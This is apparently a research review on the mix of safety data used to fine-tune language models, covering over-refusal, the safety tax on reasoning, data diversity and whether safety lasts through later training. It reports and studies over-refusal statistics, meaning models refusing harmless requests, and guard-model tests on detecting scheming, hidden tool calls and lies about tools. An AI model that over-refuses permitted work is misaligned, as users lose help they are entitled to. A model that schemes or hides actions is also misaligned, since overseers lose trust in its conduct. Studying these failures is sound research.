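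With 100 examples, the model has almost certainly seen every common kind but only about 5% of the rare ones, so it covers 52% of harmful requests. With 1,000 examples it covers 70%, and with 2,000 it covers 82%. The first 100 examples therefore add more coverage than the next 1,900. Real models generalise between kinds, so their coverage starts higher and levels off sooner, but the remaining failures still tend to be unusual requests that another random batch is unlikely to include. A developer can get more from each example by looking for those gaps, as NVIDIA did with its automated attack.

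### Why over-refusal rises

Suppose a model decides whether to refuse a request by adding up a weight for each word. Training it to refuse "how do I kill a person" raises the weights of both "kill" and "person", because either word predicts the refusal. This also raises the score of "how do I kill weeds", which contains "kill". If "kill" appears only in harmful training requests, no example lowers its weight again.

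Language models use richer features than single words, but the logic is similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces over-refusal to the similar effects that harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful have on the model during training. Updates that make the model comply less with harmful requests therefore also make it refuse more harmless ones.

Over-refusal can also keep rising after harmful compliance has stopped falling. Training keeps raising the scores of requests the model already refuses, which also pushes similar but harmless requests above the refusal threshold. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained with 256 safety demonstrations consisting of bare refusals, complied with 3% of harmful requests on one test and 48% of the harmless requests in XSTest. With 2,048 demonstrations, it complied with 1% and 16%, respectively.

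The result was very different when the demonstrations gave the reason for declining but left out the refusal sentence. The model complied with 71% of the harmless requests, whether it had seen 256 demonstrations or 1,024, and with only 2% to 3% of the harmful ones. When the demonstrations included both the refusal sentence and the reason, compliance with harmless requests fell back to between 36% and 39%. A stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" fits any request, while a reason has to mention something about the particular request, which may be why the stock phrase spreads so easily to harmless ones.

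*DataRx* (2026) found the same general trade-off with safety data mixed into later fine-tuning. It also found that a larger share of noisy examples could make a model less safe.

### Harmless examples that look harmful

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their models over-refused because the training data had too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the scoring picture, a helpful answer to "how do I kill weeds" pushes the weight of "kill" back down. The model can then fit both examples only by relying on "person" and "weeds", the words that distinguish them. Meta added such borderline prompts to the training data for its next generation of models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

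*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) builds such examples systematically. The method extracts the harmless parts of each harmful training request, which may have become triggers for refusal, and uses them to generate harmless requests. Training with these matched requests reduced over-refusal considerably, even with far fewer examples, whereas training with ordinary instructions left strong over-refusal.

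*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) combined 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal, and settled on 1,200 of each. A developer who wasn't trying to prevent over-refusal would include far fewer examples against it.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes its helpful training answers from the model itself. The prompts look like jailbreaks, with role-play or hypothetical framing, but contain a harmless request. The model answers each prompt four times, and if at least one answer isn't a refusal, that answer becomes the training target. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts yielded a training target.

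If the refusals had been spread evenly over the prompts, all four attempts would have failed only about 0.1% of the time. They actually failed 9% of the time, so the refusals must be concentrated on certain prompts. A weakness of the method is that it discards the prompts the model refuses most consistently, which are probably the ones where a helpful example would teach it the most. A developer could ask a different model to answer those.

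In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), borderline examples improved the trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance but did not remove it. Adding harmless requests that look harmful sharply reduced over-refusal but raised harmful compliance from near zero. Adding harmless counterparts to harmful requests on the same topic made the model more precise near the boundary between them, though it also missed slightly more harmful requests. The model still made fewer errors of both kinds with these examples than with a public set of ready-made helpful answers.

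### The Manacá scan

The second design, in which the safety data stays fixed, appears in a small experiment from Brazil. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, fine-tuned a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on 291,223 general examples and then gave it a short second stage of safety training. They ran this second stage six times. Each run used the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, plus enough general data to make up between 10% and 60% of the mixture. Five of the runs came out as follows:

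| General data | Refusals as share of examples | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 30% | 59% | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

The fall from 11 wrongly refused requests to 2 is probably real. The other changes are too small to interpret, as Menezes and colleagues acknowledge. A model that refuses 16 out of 16 harmful requests could easily have a true refusal rate of 85%, and each mixture had only one training run.

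They recommend 40% general data because it gave the highest harmonic mean of the fraction of harmful requests refused and the fraction of harmless requests answered. One more harmful answer at 40% would have lowered its score below those for 30% and 50%.

The safety share in the scan also depends heavily on whether the total covers one stage of fine-tuning or both. At the recommended setting, refusals made up about half of the second stage but only about 0.5% of all examples across the two stages. A developer who made refusals about half of a whole fine-tuning mixture would get a very different model.

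General data worked here even though ordinary instructions did little in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, possibly because the models were making different errors. A model whose second stage consists almost entirely of refusals may learn to refuse by default, and any ordinary request with a helpful answer counteracts that. Once the model no longer refuses by default, the remaining errors involve particular words and topics, which ordinary instructions rarely contain.

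The earlier versions of the Manacá model fit this explanation. With about 11% general data, the model refused 17 of the 34 harmless requests. Raising general data to 49% reduced the refusals to 8, but the model still wrongly refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis. Increasing the helpful answers from 145 to 280, with extra copies of good answers about crises, reduced the refusals to 4. On a larger test, the final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

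### The safety tax on reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Safety training can damage this ability, and researchers call the loss the *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it through the change in reasoning performance,

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where θ₀ and θ are the model's parameters before and after safety training, and J is its reasoning performance. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. Otherwise there is no tax.

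The term "safety tax" comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues' *Safety Tax* (2025). They trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, for five passes on 1,000 safety demonstrations. In one version, every demonstration had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In the other, the demonstrations came from SafeChain, a public dataset with long chains of thought.

| Training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
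|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Short, fixed reasoning and a refusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Long chains of thought | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the reasoning score. The long chains of thought lowered the reasoning score less, but they also reduced harmful answers much less. When another model, LIMO32B, was trained on the long chains of thought, its score on graduate-level science questions fell by eight points and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

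Safety data made up 100% of this training stage. The mixture contained no maths examples, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much skill a model would lose at a 3% or 10% share. It does show that the share alone doesn't determine the loss. Both versions used the same share and number of examples, but one lost 31 points and the other lost 7.

It is less clear which property of the demonstrations was responsible. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, so brevity may not have been the problem. Repeating identical reasoning a thousand times is a more likely cause, because it teaches the model to stop thinking about the question. Training on another model's style of reasoning may also have disrupted the model's own. When Huang and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model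 on SafeChain, whose answers came from a related DeepSeek model, the model lost only one point in science. But its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the training may have had a weak effect overall.

### Same prompts, different training

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared training methods more directly in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. All three methods drew on the same 40,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The first fine-tuned the model on SafeChain's answers, which a larger model had written. In the second, the model wrote its own safe answers with an instruction to refuse, and was then trained on them without the instruction.

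The third method, *on-policy self-distillation*, has no fixed answers to copy. The model being trained, called the student, writes its own answer to each prompt. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the same answer along with an extra instruction, such as that the request is harmful and the model must refuse. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token closer to the teacher's, and so reduces the sum

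Σ_t D( p_teacher(· | instruction, prompt, y_<t) , p_student(· | prompt, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer so far and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. When teacher and student agree, the token has almost no effect. Fu and colleagues found that the disagreement was largest in the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model commits itself to complying or refusing. Ordinary fine-tuning treats every token of the answer alike, so it also changes how the model writes the rest.

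| Model | Training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Reasoning and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | None | 65.9% | 1.7% | 51.7% |
| | Larger model's answers | 46.7% | 2.5% | 39.1% |
| | Own answers, fine-tuning | 19.0% | 14.8% | 44.3% |
| | Self-distillation | 15.4% | 6.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | None | 27.3% | 0.8% | 84.0% |
| | Larger model's answers | 34.0% | 0.8% | 84.3% |
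| | Own answers, fine-tuning | 1.1% | 8.1% | 83.3% |
| | Self-distillation | 1.9% | 6.2% | 86.6% |

Changing the method reduced the smaller model's tax from almost 13 points to under 4. The larger model appears to have no tax with self-distillation, but the gain comes entirely from two coding tests. Its scores on the three mathematics and science tests fell by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

Fu and colleagues also trained two small models on 24 data mixtures each, with 8 to 128 harmful prompts and between one and ten harmless prompts for each harmful one. Self-distillation gave a better combined safety score than fine-tuning on the model's own answers in all 24 mixtures for one model and 22 for the other. It also did better when they kept the usual ratio and used only 10% of the full dataset.

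However, the combined score averages harmful compliance with over-refusal, so it can hide large changes in one of them. In a related set of runs with 96 harmful prompts and 96 to 960 harmless ones, the smallest model's combined score had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts disguised as attacks averaged 23.5% with a standard deviation of 18.4 points. Changing the teacher's instruction moved the combined score by 20 points, so the method mattered more than the mixture by that measure, but a user with a harmless request might have noticed the mixture more.

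The grid of mixtures doesn't include reasoning scores either, so the evidence that the method affects the tax more than the share does is indirect. It consists of large differences between methods at a fixed share, and the OpenAI run in which a 5% share of RL compute caused no measured loss of skill. An experiment that varied both the method and the share, and measured reasoning each time, would be more convincing. Until then, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* is a reason to keep monitoring the share whenever training updates all the weights.

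### Choosing a share

Suppose a developer trains five copies of a model with different safety shares, counted in examples, and gets the invented results below. To compare them, the developer combines the two errors into a cost,

C(s) = w·h(s) + (1 − w)·r(s)

where w is the weight on harmful compliance. The last three columns give this cost for three choices of w.

| Safety share | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal (borderline requests) | Skill | Cost, w = 0.2 | Cost, w = 0.5 | Cost, w = 0.9 |
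|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 4% | 70.0 | 9.2 | 17.0 | 27.4 |
| 2% | 14% | 6% | 70.0 | **7.6** | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| 5% | 6% | 11% | 69.8 | 10.0 | **8.5** | 6.5 |
| 10% | 4% | 20% | 69.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 | **5.6** |
| 20% | 3.5% | 32% | 68.0 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 6.4 |

The best share is 2%, 5% or 10%, depending on w. Measurements alone can't determine which is right, because w reflects how bad the developer thinks each error is. A developer might choose a high w for a model that answers questions about dangerous viruses and a lower one for a novelist's writing assistant.

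Raising the share of safety data from 5% to 10% reduces harmful compliance by 2 points and raises over-refusal by 9, so it is worthwhile only if a point of harmful compliance is at least 4.5 times as bad as a point of over-refusal. For the step from 10% to 20%, it must be at least 24 times as bad.

These ratios compare rates, but harmful and borderline requests aren't equally common. If a million conversations include 1,000 harmful requests and 20,000 borderline ones, raising the share of safety data from 5% to 10% prevents 20 harmful answers and causes 1,800 unnecessary refusals. The developer then has to decide whether one harmful answer is worse than 90 unnecessary refusals. It clearly is if the answer helps with a weapon, but clearly not if it's a recipe for a cocktail with a swear word in its name, so it makes sense to run the calculation separately for each kind of harm.

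A developer can set a limit on the loss of skill. A limit of half a point rules out the 10% and 20% mixtures, whatever the value of w. The size of the test also matters, because with 200 harmful test requests, the difference between 6% and 4% is 12 answers against 8, which could easily be chance. Measuring that difference reliably would take about 2,000 requests.

The developer can also try to improve the curves instead of choosing a point on them. Suppose adding borderline examples to the 10% mixture lowers over-refusal from 20% to 9% and raises harmful compliance from 4% to 5%. With equal weights, the average of the two rates falls from 12.0% to 7.0%, which is lower than in any row of the table.

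In Fu and colleagues' work, the choice of weights determined which of two variants of their method scored higher. Their combined score averages three tests of harmful compliance and two of over-refusal, so harmful compliance has a weight (w) of 0.6. The first variant had 11.8% harmful compliance and 10.3% over-refusal, and the second had 15.4% and 6.4%. The first scored higher, 88.8 to 88.2, but the second would have narrowly won with equal weights. They chose the second, arguing that users notice needless refusals most.

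### Whether larger models need a smaller share

The main evidence that larger models need a smaller share of safety data comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The version with 8 billion parameters needed a higher proportion of safety data than the version with 70 billion to reach comparable safety. The larger model was also better at telling borderline requests from harmful ones, so it achieved a better balance between refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones. This may be because a larger model already has more precise concepts and needs fewer examples to distinguish killing weeds from killing a person.

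Still, this is one comparison between two sizes in one family of models, made by the company that built them. It gives no formula for how the required share falls as models get larger. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar patterns in LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but they didn't test whether the number of demonstrations needed depends on model size.

The results from Fu and colleagues also suggest that larger models need less additional safety data, but they are hard to interpret. After self-distillation on the same prompts, harmful compliance was 15.4% in the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 3.9% with 1.7 billion and 1.9% with 8 billion. But the larger models were already safer before this training, and over-refusal didn't fall steadily with size (6.4%, 11.9% and 6.2%). A larger model may need less additional safety data partly because its developer had already included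 more in an earlier stage.

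## Whether more varied safety data reliably helps

A developer who has settled on a safety share can fill it with one kind of situation or with many. Most advice favours many, but safety data can vary in at least six ways, and a dataset that is varied in one of them may be uniform in the others. Suppose a model has learned to refuse when someone asks it to forge a prescription. The developer could then vary:

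- the harm topic, by adding requests for phishing emails or stolen passwords
- the wording, by hiding the same request in a short story
- the language, by asking in Bulgarian or Swahili
- the interface, by placing the request in an inbox that the model manages with software tools
- the model's role, by putting the model in charge of the pharmacy's records and giving it a reason to falsify one
- the type of response, by having the model explain how to get a prescription legally instead of just refusing

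A safety dataset of a thousand requests on a hundred topics varies only in topic if every request is typed in English into a chat window and gets the same apology.

### What changes along with variety

More varied safety datasets are usually also larger. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), one training set has 2,889 examples in English, and another has the same number in each of 12 languages, or 34,668 in total. If the second set produces a safer model, the reason could be the extra languages or the twelve times as much data.

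Developers who add a new topic to a dataset often write the new examples with a better model, filter them more strictly or make them harder, so quality and difficulty tend to change along with variety. A broad dataset is also more likely to contain examples close to the test questions, so a model trained on it can score well even if it has learned no general lesson.

A clean experiment would vary only the number of harm categories in the safety data. One copy of a model would train on 1,000 safety demonstrations from a single category, and another on 10 from each of 100 categories. Both sets of answers should come from the same writer, have the same average length and pass through the same filter. The test would use only categories absent from both sets. The experiment should also be repeated with several different single categories, since demonstrations about fraud may improve a model's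 safety more than demonstrations about profanity.

If both copies did well on the new categories, a single category would be enough to bring out a general concept of harm. If both did badly, the model would be learning one category at a time, and training on a hundred categories would help little with the next one. Variety is useful between these extremes, when the categories share a rule that examples from just one category leave ambiguous. For example, a thousand refusals to help with fraud fit both "refuse anything about money" and "refuse to hurt people", but adding ten refusals about poison would rule out the first.

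Del Pinal and colleagues came close to this design. They trained narrow models on 500 safety demonstrations about either harassment or illegal acts, and broad models on 500 demonstrations spread over many categories. The original model gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of the harmful test requests, and even the least successful narrow model cut that rate by about 56 percentage points. The broad models were safer still, but they had trained on the kinds of harm in the test, while the narrow models mostly had not. The broad models' advantage could therefore come from learning a more general lesson or from familiarity with the test categories.

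The content of the answers also mattered. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote them according to four sets of principles. The model based on virtue ethics was the safest of those trained on broad data, while the model based on consequentialism was the safest of those trained only on harassment. A developer who compares principles on a broad dataset may therefore pick one that generalises less well from narrow data.

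Nadaf's experiment with harmful data controlled better for quantity, because it spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains and still produced more general misalignment. That is some evidence that topic variety matters by itself, although good conduct may not spread in the same way.

### Missing harm topics

Another approach is to remove topics from a broad dataset and test the model on them. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) gave LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, safety training without privacy examples, and the model still behaved safely on privacy requests. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four of 16 topics, chosen at random, from the training data of a classifier that detects unsafe prompts. On three of the four, the classifier did about as well as one trained on all 16.

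These results are consistent with OpenAI's health-only run, in which good conduct carried over from medicine to programming. But the removal experiments kept most of the other topics, so they show that a broad dataset can make up for a missing topic, not that a narrow dataset would have been enough.

### Behaviour-aware sampling

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples a developer should choose when there is room for only a few. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset.

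Their method, *behaviour-aware sampling*, spreads the examples across harm categories and keeps only refusals of harmful requests. The full dataset also contains safe but helpful replies to harmful requests, ordinary help with harmless requests, and needless refusals of harmless ones.

The table gives the average harm score of the model's answers to harmful prompts, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe). Without safety data, the score was 2.37.

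| Safety examples added | Random choice | Balanced categories | Balanced categories, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The headline result is a 41% reduction in harm from 100 examples, or 0.5% extra data. (The paper's abstract gives 0.05%, but 100 is 0.5% of 20,000.) The variant that produced this result selects the refusals most similar to known examples of each harm category, and it scored 1.39. Since 100 random examples already lowered the score to 1.84, the selection method accounts for a little under half of the reduction. The result comes from a single run, and the same variant did slightly worse with 150 examples than with 100.

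Balancing the categories had little effect by itself. The gain was clearest at 150 examples, and there was almost none at 100 or 500. One reason is that 100 random examples will almost certainly include every common category already. The experiment therefore compares a varied dataset with a slightly more even one, and does not test whether broad data works better than narrow data.

Keeping only refusals helped more at 100 examples, even though it made the responses less varied. This isn't surprising, because refusals improve a harm score, while the other response types either show ordinary help or teach the model to refuse when it shouldn't. The combined method also beat random selection in four other models, but that comparison changed both the balance of categories and the type of response.

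A developer who also cares about over-refusal has a reason to vary the responses. Pham and colleagues found that adding more refusals made the model refuse more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) traces false refusals to safety data with varied prompts but nearly identical answers. In that case, adding more kinds of request wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would learn to give the same stock answer to an even wider range of prompts.

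### STAR-1

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) made diversity the first principle of *STAR-1*, a dataset of just 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources in eight harm categories, and removing near-duplicates left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about a written policy for each request's category, then answered the request. GPT-4o scored the answers for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly discarding examples from overrepresented sources and categories.

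Training on this set raised the average safety rate of five reasoning models from 54% to 94%, while their average reasoning score fell by 1.1 points. It would be natural to credit the diversity, but the follow-up experiments tested other features. They used two of the models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters:

| Training data | Average safety rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 41% |
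| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 67% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 examples | 71% |
| STAR-1 method, 1,000 lower-scoring examples | 80% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 top-scoring examples | 92% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added about 4 points, while stricter filtering of the STAR-1 examples added about 12. Removing the reasoning from the answers also greatly lowered the safety rate, especially in the smaller model, where it fell from 90% to 54%. None of the comparisons changed the number of categories or sources, or left out the balancing step. STAR-1 is therefore good evidence that quality can matter more than quantity, but not that its diversity helped.

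Wang, Tu and colleagues varied the type of response in a separate experiment on over-refusal. They used GPT-4o to turn the harmful requests into similar but harmless ones, and paired these with helpful answers. Averaged across two models, the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. The new examples were added to the original 1,000, so the amount of data changed as well.

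### Adding tools that the model never needs

The best evidence for varying the interface comes from Anthropic. Kutasov and colleagues started with the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, gave it some supervised training, and then ran RL on several mixtures of harmlessness tasks. The basic tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt, with a short system prompt or none.

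For the more varied mixtures, the researchers added tool descriptions to some of these tasks and gave them longer, more varied system prompts. For example, a system prompt might describe a situation meant to make helping with the harmful request seem acceptable. The users' requests stayed the same. The tools were never useful for answering them, and the model was always talking to a person, so the tasks still looked quite different from the honeypot evaluations.

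The model's honeypot results improved faster during training when the mixture included the varied tasks. Kutasov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant. A likely explanation is that the model learned not to treat the presence of tools, or an elaborate system prompt, as a sign that its usual standards no longer applied. New harm topics can't explain the difference because the requests didn't change, and the model couldn't have learned to use tools safely from tools it had no reason to use.

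The experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't show which of the two mattered. A system prompt that argues for helping also makes a task harder, and models can learn more from harder tasks in RL. Some of the gain may have come from difficulty rather than variety. One run with only the tools and another with only the new system prompts would help separate these effects. It would also be useful to know whether the varied tasks produce a better final model or just an equally good one in fewer steps.

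Images are a second example of an interface gap. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* compared two safety datasets for LLaVA, one with only text (from Bianchi and colleagues) and one that included images. The text-only data made LLaVA safer on text requests but wasn't enough for a model that also accepts images. Leaving out privacy examples did much less harm than leaving out images, although the text-only and image datasets also differed in content.

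There is less evidence about varying the model's role. The "difficult advice" data shows that a lesson can carry over from advising a person to acting alone, so a developer may not need examples of both. A direct test would compare training on advice, on action and on a mixture of the two, using the same number of tokens for each. Kutasov and colleagues report that the gains from documents, advice chats and varied RL tasks add up, and they take this as support for diversity. But each of these also added more data and taught something different.

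### New languages

Safety training seems to carry over fairly well to new languages. *ACTR* (2026) tested two reasoning models in Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese after safety training that included none of them, and found consistent gains. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 only on high-resource languages, which have plenty of available text. Attacks then succeeded 1.16% of the time on one multilingual test and 3.87% on another. The paper recommends adding lower-resource languages to make the transfer more stable, but attack success rates this low leave little room for improvement.

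Both papers used training methods that target the parts of the network involved in safety across languages, so ordinary fine-tuning might transfer less well. A low attack success rate can also mask frequent refusals of harmless requests. In the tests reported in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), attacks almost never succeeded against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, but the model often refused harmless requests in every language.

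### The guard-model test

The most careful attempt to separate variety from its side effects concerns *guard models*, which read a conversation and flag unsafe conduct. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then tested them on seven types of misconduct deliberately left out of the training data. They set each guard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary safe conversations, and measured *recall*, the percentage of unsafe conversations it caught.

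The researchers wanted to know whether training a guard on some of these seven types would help it catch the others. Some types resemble each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. For example, training a guard on hidden tool calls raised its recall for lies about failed or missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%.

To control for such similarities, they compared two ways of using the same extra data. In the first, they trained six guards, each on a different extra type, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard on all six types. Both setups can benefit from a type that resembles the missing one, so if the single guard does better, it probably learned something from the combination.

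The results below are for guards based on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Misconduct left out of training | Original guard | Six guards, one extra type each | One guard, six extra types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lies about failed or missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
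| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Learning the types together helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool calls. It made little difference to most of the others, but recall for jailbreaks was seven points lower. The researchers repeated the test with six base models of different sizes. With all six, the single guard was better at detecting scheming and worse at detecting attempts to control the user. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse data alone to catch unforeseen misconduct.

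However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, which may wrongly flag only 1% of safe conversations. Each of the six separate guards may also flag 1%, so together they may flag up to 6%. The guard trained on six extra types had higher recall than the original guard in 37 of the 42 combinations of base model and misconduct, and lower recall in three. Adding new types of misconduct therefore usually helped, although the benefit often came from more data or a similar example rather than from variety itself.

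A guard model also classifies conduct rather than producing it. It can learn to recognise flattery without making any assistant less flattering. Training an assistant to act well might strengthen a general character, which could make good conduct generalise more widely than a classifier's judgements do. The results are a reason to doubt that variety always helps, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much it would help an assistant.

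### Which kinds of variety to add

The evidence is strongest for varying the interface, which can take little extra work because Anthropic's researchers could reuse their existing requests. Adding harm topics has the most support when a dataset covers very few of them. Once it covers a dozen or so, balancing them more evenly seems to add little. Helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful are worth including because they reduce over-refusal, even if they make the model slightly less safe. Adding languages seems less urgent because safety training often carries over to new ones.

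None of these experiments isolates the effect of varying the model's role or the wording of requests. They also don't compare training on one harm category with training on a hundred, while keeping the number of examples fixed and testing only on new categories. Such experiments would not take much compute, at least for small models. Wang, Tu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on their 1,000 examples in 45 minutes on eight graphics processors.

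## Whether safe behaviour lasts through later capability training

A well-chosen safety dataset is of little use if later training undoes its effects. A developer that has taught a model to refuse harmful requests usually goes on to train it on mathematics, programming or office work, and customers may then fine-tune it on their own data. If safe behaviour lasts through these stages, the developer needs to train it only once. Otherwise, every later stage needs its own safety data, and the total amount grows with each new capability.

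Models can quickly lose ordinary skills when they are later trained on something else, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. A small model that Li and colleagues trained first on mathematics and then on general knowledge lost nearly all its mathematical ability. Researchers disagree about whether safe behaviour is lost as easily.

### How harmless data erodes safe conduct

Later training can make a model less safe even if the data contains nothing harmful. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model only on school maths problems. The same weights affect both its maths and its refusals, so an update that improves the maths can also make the model more likely to explain how to make a bomb. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the maths solutions, so it doesn't penalise this change.

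Let g_c be the gradient of the capability loss and g_s the gradient of the safety loss. A small training step of size η on capability examples changes the safety loss by approximately

−η · (g_s · g_c)

Later capability training also lowers the safety loss if the capability and safety gradients point in similar directions, but raises it if they point in opposing directions. Without safety data, no training signal corrects that increase.

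One likely source of conflict is that every example in a maths dataset shows the model answering rather than declining. Fu and colleagues found that roughly the first ten tokens determine whether a model complies or refuses. A slightly stronger tendency to start answering may therefore turn some refusals into compliance.

*GR-SAP* measures this damage in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 during training on GSM8K maths problems. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 10.5% before training to 21.5% after 3,000 steps, then only to 22.9% after 7,000. Most of the increase came early, so a developer can't assume that a short capability stage is safe without safety data.

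The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also affects how much safe behaviour lasts through later training. *DataRx* tested two learning rates, one ten times the other. The higher rate generally gave better task scores, but also much larger losses of safety in all three models tested. A developer who raises the learning rate to get more skill from the same examples should expect to need more protection against these losses.

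A simplified calculation shows what replay can do about this. Suppose a single number x measures how far the model has drifted from its safe state. Let the safety loss be ½kx², and let the capability loss fall steadily by p for each unit of drift. If safety data has weight a in the mixture, training minimises

−(1 − a)·p·x + a·½kx²

The minimum is at a drift of x = p/(kλ), where λ = a/(1 − a) and a is the replay share. Without replay, the drift has no limit. It stops at 99·p/k with a 1% share, at 9·p/k with 10% and at about 2.3·p/k with 30%. Even a small share limits the drift, and each further increase reduces it by less.

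*GR-SAP* gives an upper bound on the loss of safety that has a similar 1/λ term, plus terms for how much the replayed data differs from the original safety data. If those differences stay the same, both the bound and the simple calculation favour more replay, but the experiments turned out differently.

### Replaying data that the model writes itself

Developers seldom publish their safety data, which makes replay difficult for anyone fine-tuning someone else's model. *GR-SAP* has the model write a substitute. The model generates safety-related questions and answers them, and a filter removes duplicates and irrelevant questions. A guard model then looks for unsafe answers, which the method replaces with safe ones. The resulting examples replace task examples to make up 10% of the fine-tuning set, so its size doesn't change.

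The researchers fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics, common-sense reasoning and medical questions, and repeated each run three times. They also tried two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, at the same 10% share. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | No safety data | Model's own data | Aegis | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
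| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 14.01 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 6.28 | 0.58 | 3.62 | 31.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.41 | 10.70 | 11.78 | 42.21 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 45.54 | 13.68 | 12.81 | 43.42 |

The model's own data reduced unsafe answers in every case. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose original safety data is public, and replaying that data resulted in 0.60% unsafe answers, about the same as with the substitute. This is the cleanest test of replay in the usual sense, but OLMo 2 gave so few unsafe answers without replay that there was little room for improvement.

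With Llama 3, most of the benefit came from correcting mistakes that the model was already making before its maths training. When the researchers replayed its answers uncorrected, including the unsafe ones, the rate was 5.91%, hardly better than with no replay. Removing the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, but replacing them with safe ones lowered it to 0.58%. Replaying corrected answers was therefore as much new safety training as preservation of the old, which suggests that part of the replay budget should go towards finding the model's current failures.

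*DataRx* supports this with a different experiment. The researchers sorted harmful requests from Aegis into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then paired every request with the same stock refusal. In all three models, training on the requests answered unsafely led to fewer unsafe answers than training on those already refused. Because the refusals were identical, their wording can't explain the difference.

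In *GR-SAP*, a 10% share of safety data was enough, and raising it to 30% often led to more unsafe answers. For Llama 3 on WildJailbreak, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.86% to 8.07% when the training task was GSM8K, and from 0.62% to 4.54% when it was MATH, a harder set of problems. The researchers suggest that the extra data adds noise that blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

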